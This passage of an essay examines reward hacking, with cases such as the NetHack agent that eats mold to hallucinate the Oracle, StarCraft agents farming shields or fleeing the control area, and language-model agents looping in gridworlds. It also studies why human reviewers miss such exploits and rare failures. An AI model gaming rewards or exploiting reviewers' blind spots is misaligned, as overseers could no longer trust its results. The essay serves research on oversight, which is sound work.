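| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, sharply |
| COVID-19 response | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No |
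| COVID-19 response | No penalty for political cost | Yes, sharply |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Added penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, but not sharply |

In the four cases with a sharp drop, behaviour changed qualitatively once the network passed a certain size. For example, smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway, while larger ones held them on the ramp. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed strict rules much earlier, when the public could see little sign of an epidemic. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low.

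A small improvement in a system's skill can cause a sharp drop in true reward. Suppose the intended behaviour earns 10 points on both the written reward and the true one. An exploit earns 12 points on the written reward if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and is worth 2 on the true reward either way. If the system succeeds at the exploit 80 percent of the time, the exploit averages 9.6 points on the written reward, so the intended behaviour scores higher. At 85 percent, the exploit averages 10.2 points and becomes the better choice. Switching to it lowers the true reward from 10 to 2, even though the system's skill has barely changed and the reward function is the same.

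A plot of the true reward for several weaker systems would have shown a flat line at 10. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the written reward rose quickly at the threshold, but a sudden rise looks like success to a team that can't measure the true reward.

Comparing the two rewards on ordinary runs may not help either. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two over 30 runs, using networks from early in training and networks that had reached their highest written reward. The correlation was lower for the trained networks but still strongly positive in most cases, even where reward hacking occurred. Only the reward that used average speed in place of commute time had a negative correlation.

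Capability depends on more than network size. In Riverraid, giving too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks got larger, but training a network for longer on what appears to be the same reward made the true reward rise at first and then fall. A "no" in the table therefore means only that one way of making the system stronger didn't expose the error.

Stronger systems do not always do worse. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small gridworlds where a hidden reward tracked the true objective. In one gridworld, the hidden reward reached about 10 in two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, and about 25 with a 14-billion-parameter model. In another, models of both sizes learned to step back and forth over a single arrow for points and never completed the laps they were supposed to do.

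Because nobody can predict where a threshold lies, Pan and colleagues looked for a way to detect when a system had crossed one. They compared the choices of a fairly small network, which people had checked and found acceptable, with those of other networks in the same situations. The more a network's choices differed, the more suspicious it was rated. They scored three versions of this detector by how often it rated a problematic network as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

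No version of the detector worked well on every task. One scored 88 percent on the COVID-19 task but 57 percent when the traffic reward had the wrong scope. Another scored 89 percent on a traffic task but 45 percent on COVID-19, slightly worse than guessing. Without knowing the true reward, a reviewer couldn't tell which detector was right. The scores are also rough, because the COVID-19 task had only 13 networks. Even a reliable detector of this type would measure only how unusual a behaviour is. A better policy is unusual too, so people would still have to judge whether the behaviour was good or bad.

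The reviewer would then have to judge the unusual behaviour, which could be easy or hard. Anyone can see that a car parked on a ramp isn't merging. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered patients' risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit offsets the cost of about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, which a reviewer couldn't see by watching a patient's blood sugar.

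### Sixteen squares and a dungeon

Reward errors can be hard to spot even in small environments. The smaller version of Hungry Thirsty has 16 squares, and with hunger and thirst that makes 64 states for each placement of food and water, few enough to list on one page. About half of the trained designers still wrote a reward function that failed in at least one layout.

An agent's behaviour can be misleading even in a small world. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a set of teaching exercises, includes a gridworld with pits. When the researchers set the reward for falling into a pit at +5, the agent headed for one, and they mistook this for reward hacking. The best policy avoids the pits unless that reward exceeds about 7.8, so the agent hadn't learned well enough. At +20 it behaved the same way, but this time the reward function was at fault. The researchers could tell the two cases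 apart by calculating the best policy, which is easy in a small gridworld and usually impossible in a large one.

Some failures in enormous environments, meanwhile, are obvious. Dharna and colleagues collected several from video games:

- In StarCraft II, a war game, agents earned points for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, so the agents held off from destroying them, let the shields recover and attacked again.
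- An agent playing Pokémon Red earned rewards for seeing new images on the screen. It stayed in the first town beside some animated water and flowers, which kept producing new images.
- In a 2021 competition on NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the end.

These games have far more states than anyone could inspect, but a viewer doesn't need to inspect them. Training does the searching. The flowers take up a tiny part of the Pokémon world, and nobody would have thought to check them beforehand, but the trained agent spent its time there. A large state space hid the error from whoever wrote the reward function and then mattered much less to anyone watching the result. (To understand another NetHack agent, which sought out hallucinations in the game that made it appear to succeed, a viewer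 would have to know the rules, but that has little to do with the number of states.)

The size of the state space also matters less than the exponential count suggests, because the number of checks a reviewer needs depends on the share of situations in which the error appears. If it appears in one situation in ten, 22 situations picked at random have a 90 percent chance of including it, whether there are a thousand in total or a trillion. If an error depends on only two of 20 yes-or-no features, eight well-chosen situations cover every combination of values for every pair. Errors that depend on many features are harder to find. One that requires ten of these features to have particular values appears in one situation in 1,024, and errors that rare can occur only in a large space.

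Training tends to expose an error in the reward when the system can reach the faulty region by itself and earns more by staying there, at least once the system is capable enough. The boat in CoastRunners, for example, could go to the lagoon and stay there. In other tasks, the system doesn't control which situations arise. A car can't control the traffic it meets, and Alice's robot had no control over whether there was lava on the map. Such a system may behave well until a situation that exposes the error comes up, so reviewers have to look for one.

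## Rare events

Unlike an error in a situation nobody has tested, an error that strikes at random will eventually show up in ordinary testing. How long that takes depends on how rare the error is. If it appears in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent of one another, the chance that none of *n* reviewed runs contains it is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a glass and sweeps the pieces under the fridge in one run out of 1,000. A reviewer who watches 300 runs has about a 74 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. The reviewer would have to watch about 700 runs for an even chance of seeing the error, and about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance.

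The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when a reviewer has seen no errors. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without an error, a reviewer can be 95 percent confident only that the error appears in fewer than one run in 100. At a rate of one in 100, 10,000 households using the robot once a day would see about 100 errors a day.

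Both calculations assume independent runs, and test runs often aren't independent. Suppose a delivery robot misbehaves only in fog, which comes on one day in 100, and a reviewer has recordings of 300 test runs. If the runs took place on 300 different days scattered over several years, the chance that none of those days was foggy would be about 5 percent. If the runs took place on only ten such days, 30 a day, the chance would be about 90 percent.

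### What people conclude from a small sample

If many reviewers each watched 300 runs of the robot that hides broken glass, about 74 percent of them would never see it happen. Another 22 percent would see it once, which suggests a rate of one in 300, more than three times the true rate. The remaining 4 percent would see it more than once. The reviewers' estimates would be right on average, but most reviewers would have seen no reason to worry.

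In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues published an influential experiment on how people act on samples like these. It studied decisions from experience, in which people learn the odds by trying the options. *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* describes the usual method, in which two options appear on a screen and people click on each to see what it pays before choosing one to draw from for real. People tend to give unlikely outcomes too much weight when they read the odds in advance, but when they learn the odds by clicking, they tend to choose as if those outcomes were less likely than they are.

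Small samples are much of the reason people overlook rare events. In an example from *Influence of an Intermediate Option on the Description-Experience Gap and Information Search*, an option pays 3.28 one time in ten and 0.88 otherwise. Someone who tries it five times has a 59 percent chance of never seeing the larger payment. If they never see it, they will probably conclude that the option always pays 0.88.

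More experience doesn't always solve the problem. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, physicians with years of practice may still base a decision on a few recent or memorable cases, which probably don't include a rare harm. An engineer who has watched thousands of runs could easily do the same. Knowing that a rare event happens may not be enough either. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* reports that in several studies, people overestimated how often rare events occurred but still gave them too little weight in their choices.

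Disasters may get somewhat more attention than other rare outcomes. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which people neglected a rare outcome less if it was also extreme, but its rarity had a considerably larger effect than its extremity. The participants were choosing between gambles, not reviewing a machine. The results still suggest giving reviewers a written count of failures along with the recordings, because reading the odds seems to make people give rare outcomes more weight.

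### Rare targets in plain view

Watching more runs exposes people to more rare events, but people also miss rare things that are in plain view. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The pictures imitated the overlapping shapes in X-rays of luggage and of patients, as Wolfe later explained in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The volunteers could look at each picture for as long as they liked. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

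Fleck and Mitroff (2007, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*) suspected that the volunteers had noticed many of the tools they failed to report. When almost no pictures contain a tool, people get used to pressing the "no tool" key and may press it a moment before they realise a tool is there. To test this, Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar search with 20 people, ten of whom could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

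| | Tool in 50% of pictures | Tool in 10% | Tool in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools missed, no corrections allowed | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Tools missed, corrections allowed, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Tools missed, corrections allowed, final answers | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Corrections eliminated well over half of the misses when tools were rarest, but the final miss rate was still higher for rare tools (10 percent) than for common ones (4 percent). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a group of ten people is too small to rule out a real one. Fleck and Mitroff therefore go a little too far when they conclude that rarity doesn't raise the miss rate when people can correct themselves.

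People in this experiment spent less than three seconds on each picture on average. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers would cause many of the radiologists' mistakes. They also cited a laboratory study in which the rarity of disease had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, nevertheless found a large difference in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an added case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three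 hours, knowing they were in a study.

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30 percent) in their normal work and 12 percent in the study session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight. So the cancers were visible, and experts who took their time had overlooked them in the clinic.

Rarity wasn't the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists would presumably try harder with real patients. But flagging a mammogram in the clinic sends a woman for further tests, while flagging one in the study session had no consequences, which could have made the radiologists more willing to flag. They raised false alarms on 27 percent of healthy cases in the session and 20 percent in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance. Rarity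 is probably part of the explanation, especially since cytologists and newly trained airport screeners show similar effects, but we can't tell from this experiment how large a part.

### More caution or less attention?

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* to find out why people miss rare targets. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from everything else showed no reliable change. The demand for evidence rose about as much in professionals as in novices. The average increase is probably overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger increases and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

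The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. Someone searching for rare targets then learns over and over that "no" was the correct answer. Reviewers of AI systems seldom get feedback like this, so their shift may be smaller than the laboratory figures suggest. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people make the opposite mistake and start counting doubtful cases as examples when clear ones become rarer. A reviewer who hasn't seen any reward hacking for weeks might therefore start flagging harmless behaviour.

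Attention may matter as well. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of displays, and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, telling reviewers to flag anything doubtful won't help much, because reviewers whose minds have wandered won't have doubts to report.

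Extremely rare targets seem to be the hardest to spot. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted those items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points.

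The low prevalence effect could affect reviewers even when reward hacking is common overall, because any particular kind of hack may still be very rare. Stephen Mitroff makes the same point about mammograms. About one in 100 shows cancer, but a given sign of cancer may appear in only one in 1,000. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* found the effect in drivers' perception of hazards, even highly dangerous ones.

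A reviewer who misses some errors has to review more runs to find a rare one. If an error appears in a fraction *p* of runs and a reviewer catches a fraction *q* of the errors on the recordings, the chance of catching none in *n* runs is (1 − pq)^n. For an error that appears in one run in 1,000, a perfect reviewer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of catching it. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors, as the radiologists did in the clinic, needs about 4,300. One who catches 27 percent, as the players did with the rarest items, needs about 11,000. These figures assume that a reviewer who misses the error once may catch it the next time. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong with putting broken glass under the fridge will miss that error every time.

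### How large a penalty does a crash need?

A person who reads the reward function can see the penalty for a disaster before one happens, but it is hard to judge whether that penalty is large enough. Seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested gave driving a higher score than staying put, even if a crash was certain. The other two have a break-even crash probability, at which driving scores no better than staying put.

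If *q* is the probability of a crash, driving and staying put are worth the same when

G(stay) = (1 − q) · G(arrive) + q · G(crash)

which gives

q = (G(arrive) − G(stay)) / (G(arrive) − G(crash))

One of the two reward functions came from a 2018 paper by David Isele and colleagues about crossing intersections. The car gains 1 point for reaching the other side, loses 10 for a collision, and loses 0.01 for every time step, which lasts a fifth of a second. These priorities look cautious, because the penalty for a collision is ten times the reward for a successful crossing and 1,000 times the penalty for one step of delay.

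Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes four seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A car that crashes halfway gets −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that doesn't move before the 20-second time limit loses 0.01 points a hundred times and gets −1. Driving and waiting have the same expected return when the probability of a crash is 1.8 / 10.9, or about 0.165. Driving therefore has the higher expected return unless the car crashes in at least about one crossing in six. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, that is roughly one collision every 110 metres.

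The other reward function, from a system called LeTS-Drive, subtracts 0.1 points per time step and about 2,300 for a collision at the system's average speed. Driving and staying parked score the same on average if the car crashes in about 4 percent of 40-metre drives, or roughly once per kilometre. This was the strictest of the nine reward functions, yet a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds would still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

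These break-even points also depend on how long a trip lasts and what happens to a car that waits, so readers can't find them by comparing the weights. Isele and colleagues used a 60-second time limit for intersections where something blocked the car's view. A car that waits then loses 3 points rather than 1. If the other two returns stay the same, the break-even probability rises from 16.5 to about 35 percent, even though no weight has changed.

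The problem is even clearer in the reward function that Jianyu Chen and colleagues (2019) used for driving through a roundabout. It also subtracted 10 points for a collision, but it rewarded the car for its speed every tenth of a second, and those rewards add up.

| | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a collision | 10 | 10 |
| Return for crashing halfway | −10.1 | 601.5 |
| Return for staying put | −1 | −50 |
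| Return for arriving | 0.8 | 1,225 |
| Crash risk at which driving stops being worthwhile | 16.5% | None |

In the roundabout task, crashing halfway would score worse than staying parked only if the penalty exceeded about 660. A safe standard would require a far larger penalty. Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk teenagers is equivalent to roughly one collision per 2,000 kilometres, or one per 100,000 crossings of the intersection. To make that the break-even rate, Isele and colleagues would have to set their penalty at about 180,000 instead of 10. Someone who considers only how much worse a crash is than a late arrival is unlikely to choose a penalty that large.

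A practical argument for small penalties is that a huge penalty could teach a car that still drives badly never to move, and it would then stop improving. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the car improves. In their view, the reward function should express what people want from the car, which doesn't depend on how well it currently drives.

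The break-even rate is also only the highest crash rate at which the reward function favours driving over staying put, and a trained car may crash much less often. But a reviewer would struggle to tell by watching whether it drives well enough. A car that crashes once in 1,000 crossings is about 100 times as dangerous as the estimate for drunk teenagers, yet 300 recorded crossings would probably show no crash. To show with 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as those teenagers, a reviewer would need about 300,000 crossings without a crash.

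Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, so that the parts can be added up without weights. This would also make the penalty for a rare harm easier to judge. US government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. In 2020 the Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life, so lowering one person's risk of dying by one in 100,000 was worth $116. People can judge whether $116 is too high or too low more easily than they can judge a penalty of 180,000 points.

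### Making rare cases common

Testers can also oversample rare cases. Suppose a car encounters debris on the road on one drive in 100, and makes a dangerous mistake in one out of ten of those encounters. The mistake then occurs on one drive in 1,000, so testers need about 3,000 ordinary drives for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If they put debris on the road for every drive, 30 drives are enough.

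Staging drives past debris works only if the testers already suspect that debris matters. If they stage thirty such drives on a cloudy day, they will learn nothing about how the car handles low sun. They also need to know how often debris turns up in ordinary driving. Otherwise they can't tell whether one failure in ten staged drives means one in 1,000 ordinary drives or one in 100,000.

Oversampling can also counteract the low-prevalence effect by making reviewers expect to find something. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in the laboratory, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of them improved the detection of rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. It interrupted long periods when targets were rare with short bursts when they were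 frequent and people got feedback on their answers.

Those false alarms could be expensive. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 coding sessions, ten of which contain a reward hack, and make errors at the same rates as the radiologists. At the rates from the clinic, they would catch seven hacks and raise about 2,000 false alarms. At the rates from the study session, they would catch about nine and raise about 2,700. Whether two more hacks are worth 700 more false alarms depends on how much harm a hack does and how long it takes to dismiss a false alarm. (Cutting out ordinary sessions could have a cost too, since the models tested on TRACE did better when more of the sessions beside a hack were clean.)

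The benefit may also be limited to the kinds of error that reviewers practise on. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports experiments in which people searched for rare letters. The researchers reduced the low-prevalence effect by mixing in extra displays with known targets and telling people afterwards whether they had answered correctly. But when there were two rare target letters, people improved more on whichever appeared more often in the extra displays. Similarly, a reviewer who practises on deleted tests might get better at spotting them without getting much better at spotting padded code.

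Some alternatives don't require extra rare cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening didn't help readers detect more cancers than having two people read each mammogram. In three experiments with 125 adults in total, *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, even when the target was absent. This greatly reduced people's tendency to miss rare targets. A reviewer of an AI system could similarly pick the most suspicious run in every batch, but would still need some idea of what a suspicious run looks like.

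Evans and colleagues could insert real cancers because biopsies had confirmed them. Some of the mammograms were taken a year or two before the diagnosis, and radiologists had passed them as normal even though the cancer was visible in retrospect. A team reviewing reward functions could build a similar collection from failures in earlier systems, including ones that reviewers missed at the time, but it would contain only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

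## Unfamiliar dynamics

Practice on known failures won't help a reviewer who can't work out what a system is doing. Suppose a cleaning robot earns points for leaving floors clean and dry, as measured by a moisture sensor, and it starts turning up the heating before it mops. Warm air dries a floor faster, so the robot may have learned a sensible technique. But if the sensor reads "dry" in any room above 28 degrees, the robot may be collecting points for wet floors. A recording of the robot at the thermostat looks the same in both cases, so the reviewer can't tell them apart without knowing how the sensor behaves in a warm room.

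An environment's dynamics are unfamiliar to a person to the extent that its rules differ from how that person thinks they work. Unlike the number of possible states, unfamiliarity therefore depends on who is reviewing. For example, the engineer who built the sensor would understand the robot at once.

Only some gaps in a person's model matter. If G is the return a policy really earns and Ĝ is the return a designer would predict, the designer fails to foresee an exploit when

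Ĝ(exploit) < Ĝ(intended behaviour), but G(exploit) > G(intended behaviour)

A designer can be wrong about a hundred details of the house without harm if none of them reverses this order.

A gap that does reverse it can hide the error at two points. Before training, a designer who doesn't know about the sensor's flaw has no reason to think of the thermostat, so reading the reward function won't expose the error. After training, the behaviour is there on the screen, but a reviewer with the same gap may not recognise it as an error. (Closing the gap isn't always enough, since many people who knew the rules of Hungry Thirsty still wrote faulty rewards.)

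### An Oracle on the wrong floor

NetHack, a dungeon game, has hundreds of kinds of monster and many rules for what happens when a player fights, eats or touches them. In one standard test, AI agents must find the Oracle, a character several levels down. An agent gets 50 points for finding the Oracle and nothing for getting closer. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this test without copying human players.

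In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward to help the agent. They had a language model compare pairs of the short messages that NetHack displays, such as "The door opens.", and trained a reward model on its preferences. With both rewards, the agent completed the task in about 30 percent of games. Dharna and colleagues, who cite a later version of the paper, give the figure as 40 percent.

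When the researchers inspected the agent's behaviour, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned to do this instead:

1. It stayed alive on the first level, for thousands of turns if necessary, until it met a yellow mold.
2. It killed the mold and ate it, which causes hallucinations.
3. It found another monster and stayed close without attacking, even if the monster attacked. To a hallucinating player, monsters look like other characters in the game.
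4. If the agent survived for long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The software checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so it declared the task complete.

Whoever wrote that check assumed anything that looks like the Oracle is the Oracle, which is true unless the player is hallucinating. Agents trained on the 50 points alone never found the exception. Klissarov and colleagues think the added reward gave the agent new abilities that it could use to exploit the original reward. Pan and colleagues' larger networks likewise exploited errors that smaller ones did not. Rewording the instructions to the language model, with almost no change in meaning, produced an agent that went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. A team that used only the second wording would have had no sign that the check was faulty.

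A reviewer needs to know a lot about NetHack to explain this behaviour, but much less to notice that something is wrong. In the last moments of a successful game, the screen shows the agent near what looks like the Oracle. An experienced player would probably see the word "Hallu" at the bottom of the screen and understand that the agent is hallucinating. A newcomer might not, but could still ask how an agent on the first level had found someone who lives several levels below. A reviewer who knew nothing about molds could also have seen that the success rate was inconsistent with the number of levels visited.

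### A battle won by somebody else

The StarCraft II agents that let enemy shields recover came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. The enemies whose shields recovered were Protoss, one of the game's races.

Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, and an agent earns one point of reward for each point of damage (the numbers are invented). Killing the enemy straight away earns 150. Stripping its shields five times, letting them recover in between, earns 250 and leaves the enemy alive for the agent to attack again.

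Anyone who has played much StarCraft knows that Protoss shields regenerate, so the designers very likely knew it too, but they apparently didn't think of it when they wrote the reward. People can overlook facts they know well when they reason about an environment. Mikayel Samvelyan, who described the case to Dharna and colleagues, doesn't say how the team noticed the problem. A viewer who knows the game would probably recognize it after seeing the agents spare the same enemy two or three times, while a newcomer might mistake each pause for a tactical retreat.

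Knowledge of StarCraft would not have helped anyone predict an exploit in the same project. In early experiments without the extra reward for damage, the agents' rewards rose, and the team thought the agents were learning to win battles. Jakob Foerster recalls that the researchers looked at the behaviour and saw the agents running out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player, which is fairly competent, then took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

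The agents exploited a rule in the software connecting them to the game, so a StarCraft champion could know every unit and map without knowing the rule existed. The champion would also have seen units fighting reasonably well after crossing the boundary, because a reasonably good player was controlling them. The reward also rose, as the researchers would have expected if training had worked.

### Move 37

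In all these games, people who looked closely could tell that the behaviour was wrong. But experts can also look closely at excellent behaviour and think it is wrong, as happened in a Go match in March 2016.

In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on move 37, placing a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's. Go players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. Google estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the move. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, and David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls that some players wondered whether the person placing the stones had misplaced one. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the stone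 proved to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later, and AlphaGo won.

Farquhar and colleagues use Move 37 to argue that people can't be relied on to catch reward hacking. Set out step by step, the argument is as follows:

1. Training favours whatever earns a high reward, whether or not people understand it, so a system can learn strategies that no human understands.
2. Experts can misjudge such a strategy, as they misjudged Move 37.
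3. In Go, the reward is perfectly specified, so a strategy that wins is a good one even if it baffles everybody.
4. Where the reward may be misspecified, a baffling strategy with a high reward could be a discovery that people have never made, or it could be a bad strategy that the reward function scores wrongly.
5. People may not notice that they face this question, and if they do notice, they may not be able to answer it.

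Experts probably do misjudge strange strategies, but Move 37 is weak evidence for this. It is a single move, and it became famous enough to appear on T-shirts because it worked. AlphaGo also made an odd move early in the fifth game, which Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) says looked like a mistake but could have been creative. The experts also misjudged Move 37 only briefly, since they could see what the stone was for by the end of the game.

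How strongly a strange-looking strategy suggests an exploit depends on how often good strategies also look strange. Suppose 10 percent of high-scoring strategies are exploits, and 80 percent of exploits look strange to experts (again, these numbers are invented). If 20 percent of good strategies also look strange, the chance that a strange one is an exploit is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent. That is roughly three times the original 10 percent, although most strange strategies are still good. But if the system is so far ahead of people that 80 percent of its good strategies look strange too, the chance falls back to 10 percent, and strangeness doesn't help the reviewer identify exploits. Move 37 shows that good play sometimes looks strange, but not how often.

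Strange behaviour can be a sign of a fault. Dharna and colleagues describe how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used simulated evolution to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. Bird and Layzell withheld capacitors, which engineers normally use for this. One circuit got a nearly perfect score although it looked as if it shouldn't work. An oscilloscope showed that its frequency was jumping around. The circuit had become a radio receiver. It was amplifying signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady for the two milliseconds over which the scoring system measured them.

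A strategy can also look strange to people because the system is maximising something slightly different from what they want. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, not its margin, so it would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by 20. Late in the second game, commentators thought another of its moves was an obvious mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance, but AlphaGo was giving up points it didn't need to win.

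In the board game Diplomacy, this kind of disagreement is harder to settle. The expert player Markus Zijlstra watched the program Diplodocus win by committing to risky alliances that experienced players learn to avoid. Zijlstra suspects that people could improve their average results by copying it, but hates the thought of throwing away a game that was going well. If the true objective is the best average result, the program's play is right and Zijlstra's unease is misleading. But if the objective is to do reliably well, that unease is the first sign that the reward function has left out something that matters.

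### A reason to look

A defender of human review could accept most of this and still argue that strange behavior is useful if it prompts someone to investigate, even if it proves nothing by itself. The researchers who inspected the NetHack agent and the StarCraft agents that left the battlefield soon understood the behavior, as did Bird and Layzell once they connected an oscilloscope.

This reply works if someone notices the strange behaviour and acts on it, but often no one does. A rising reward curve doesn't reveal strange behaviour, so the StarCraft team at first believed that training was going well. The behaviour also has to seem strange to the person who sees it. Someone who has never played NetHack expects odd things to happen in it, and may find an agent eating mold no odder than the rest of the game.

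Examining unfamiliar behaviour also takes time, and reviewers will have to do more of it as systems improve, because even good behaviour will more often be unfamiliar.

Reviewers can also explain strange behaviour away. Marc Lanctot, who watched the Go match from DeepMind's London office, remembers colleagues spending an hour or two "discussing and rationalizing" what AlphaGo's plan might be. They were right to trust the program. If the StarCraft researchers had similarly trusted agents that ran away from every fight, they might have explained the retreats as clever tactics. Move 37 probably makes such explanations more tempting, because everyone in the field now knows of a case where experts wrongly doubted a machine.

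Finally, a closer look must be able to show whether the behaviour is good. The Go commentators only had to wait for the end of the game, and somebody can touch the floor to check the work of the robot that turns up the heating. When no such check exists, reviewers have only their own judgement.

### When experts' impressions can be trusted

Two psychologists with opposite reputations examined how far to trust that sense. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were remarkably good. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, found that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition is a form of recognition, and it can develop only under two conditions:

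- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
- People must have the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot babies developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because share prices already reflect any public information that would predict them.

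Professional Go players misjudged AlphaGo's Move 37 even though they seem to meet both conditions. The rules never change, every game ends with a clear result, and professionals have played thousands of games.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they use what they have learned. The two match closely in a kind learning environment but not in a wicked one, where the intuitions people learn are likely to be wrong. The paper opens with the story of a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was known for predicting which patients would get typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue before making the prediction, and was always right because the doctor's unwashed hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

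Go players had learned from games between people. Strong players hardly ever played a shoulder hit on the fifth line, so nobody had seen what would happen if an extremely strong player used one well. Good poker players likewise rarely bet far more than the pot, because they associated such bets with bad players who made them for no reason. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals while making such bets, sometimes around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. The professionals' rule of thumb had been accurate about the people they played against. Hogarth and colleagues point out that people tend to assume that the setting where they learned matches the one where they apply what they learned, and that it is often unclear how to correct for cases they have never seen.

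The commentators in Seoul did see immediately that Move 37 was abnormal. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise anomalies as a mark of real expertise, but find that people are poor at telling which of their own intuitions are correct. An expert's remark that "nobody plays like that" therefore deserves more weight than the same expert's verdict that the move is bad. This is a reason for reviewers of an unfamiliar system to record the two judgements separately.

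### From nurses and auditors to reviewers

Knowing a field helps people find errors in it, but the benefit can be narrow. Kahneman and Klein discuss a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which sorted occupations by whether experienced people performed well. Livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters performed well, while court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts did not. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and poor at others. Auditors may be skilled at checking hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. This example comes from a personal communication, so it is weaker evidence than a published experiment, but it resembles reward hacking, where the figures look fine and the reviewer has to suspect how they were produced.

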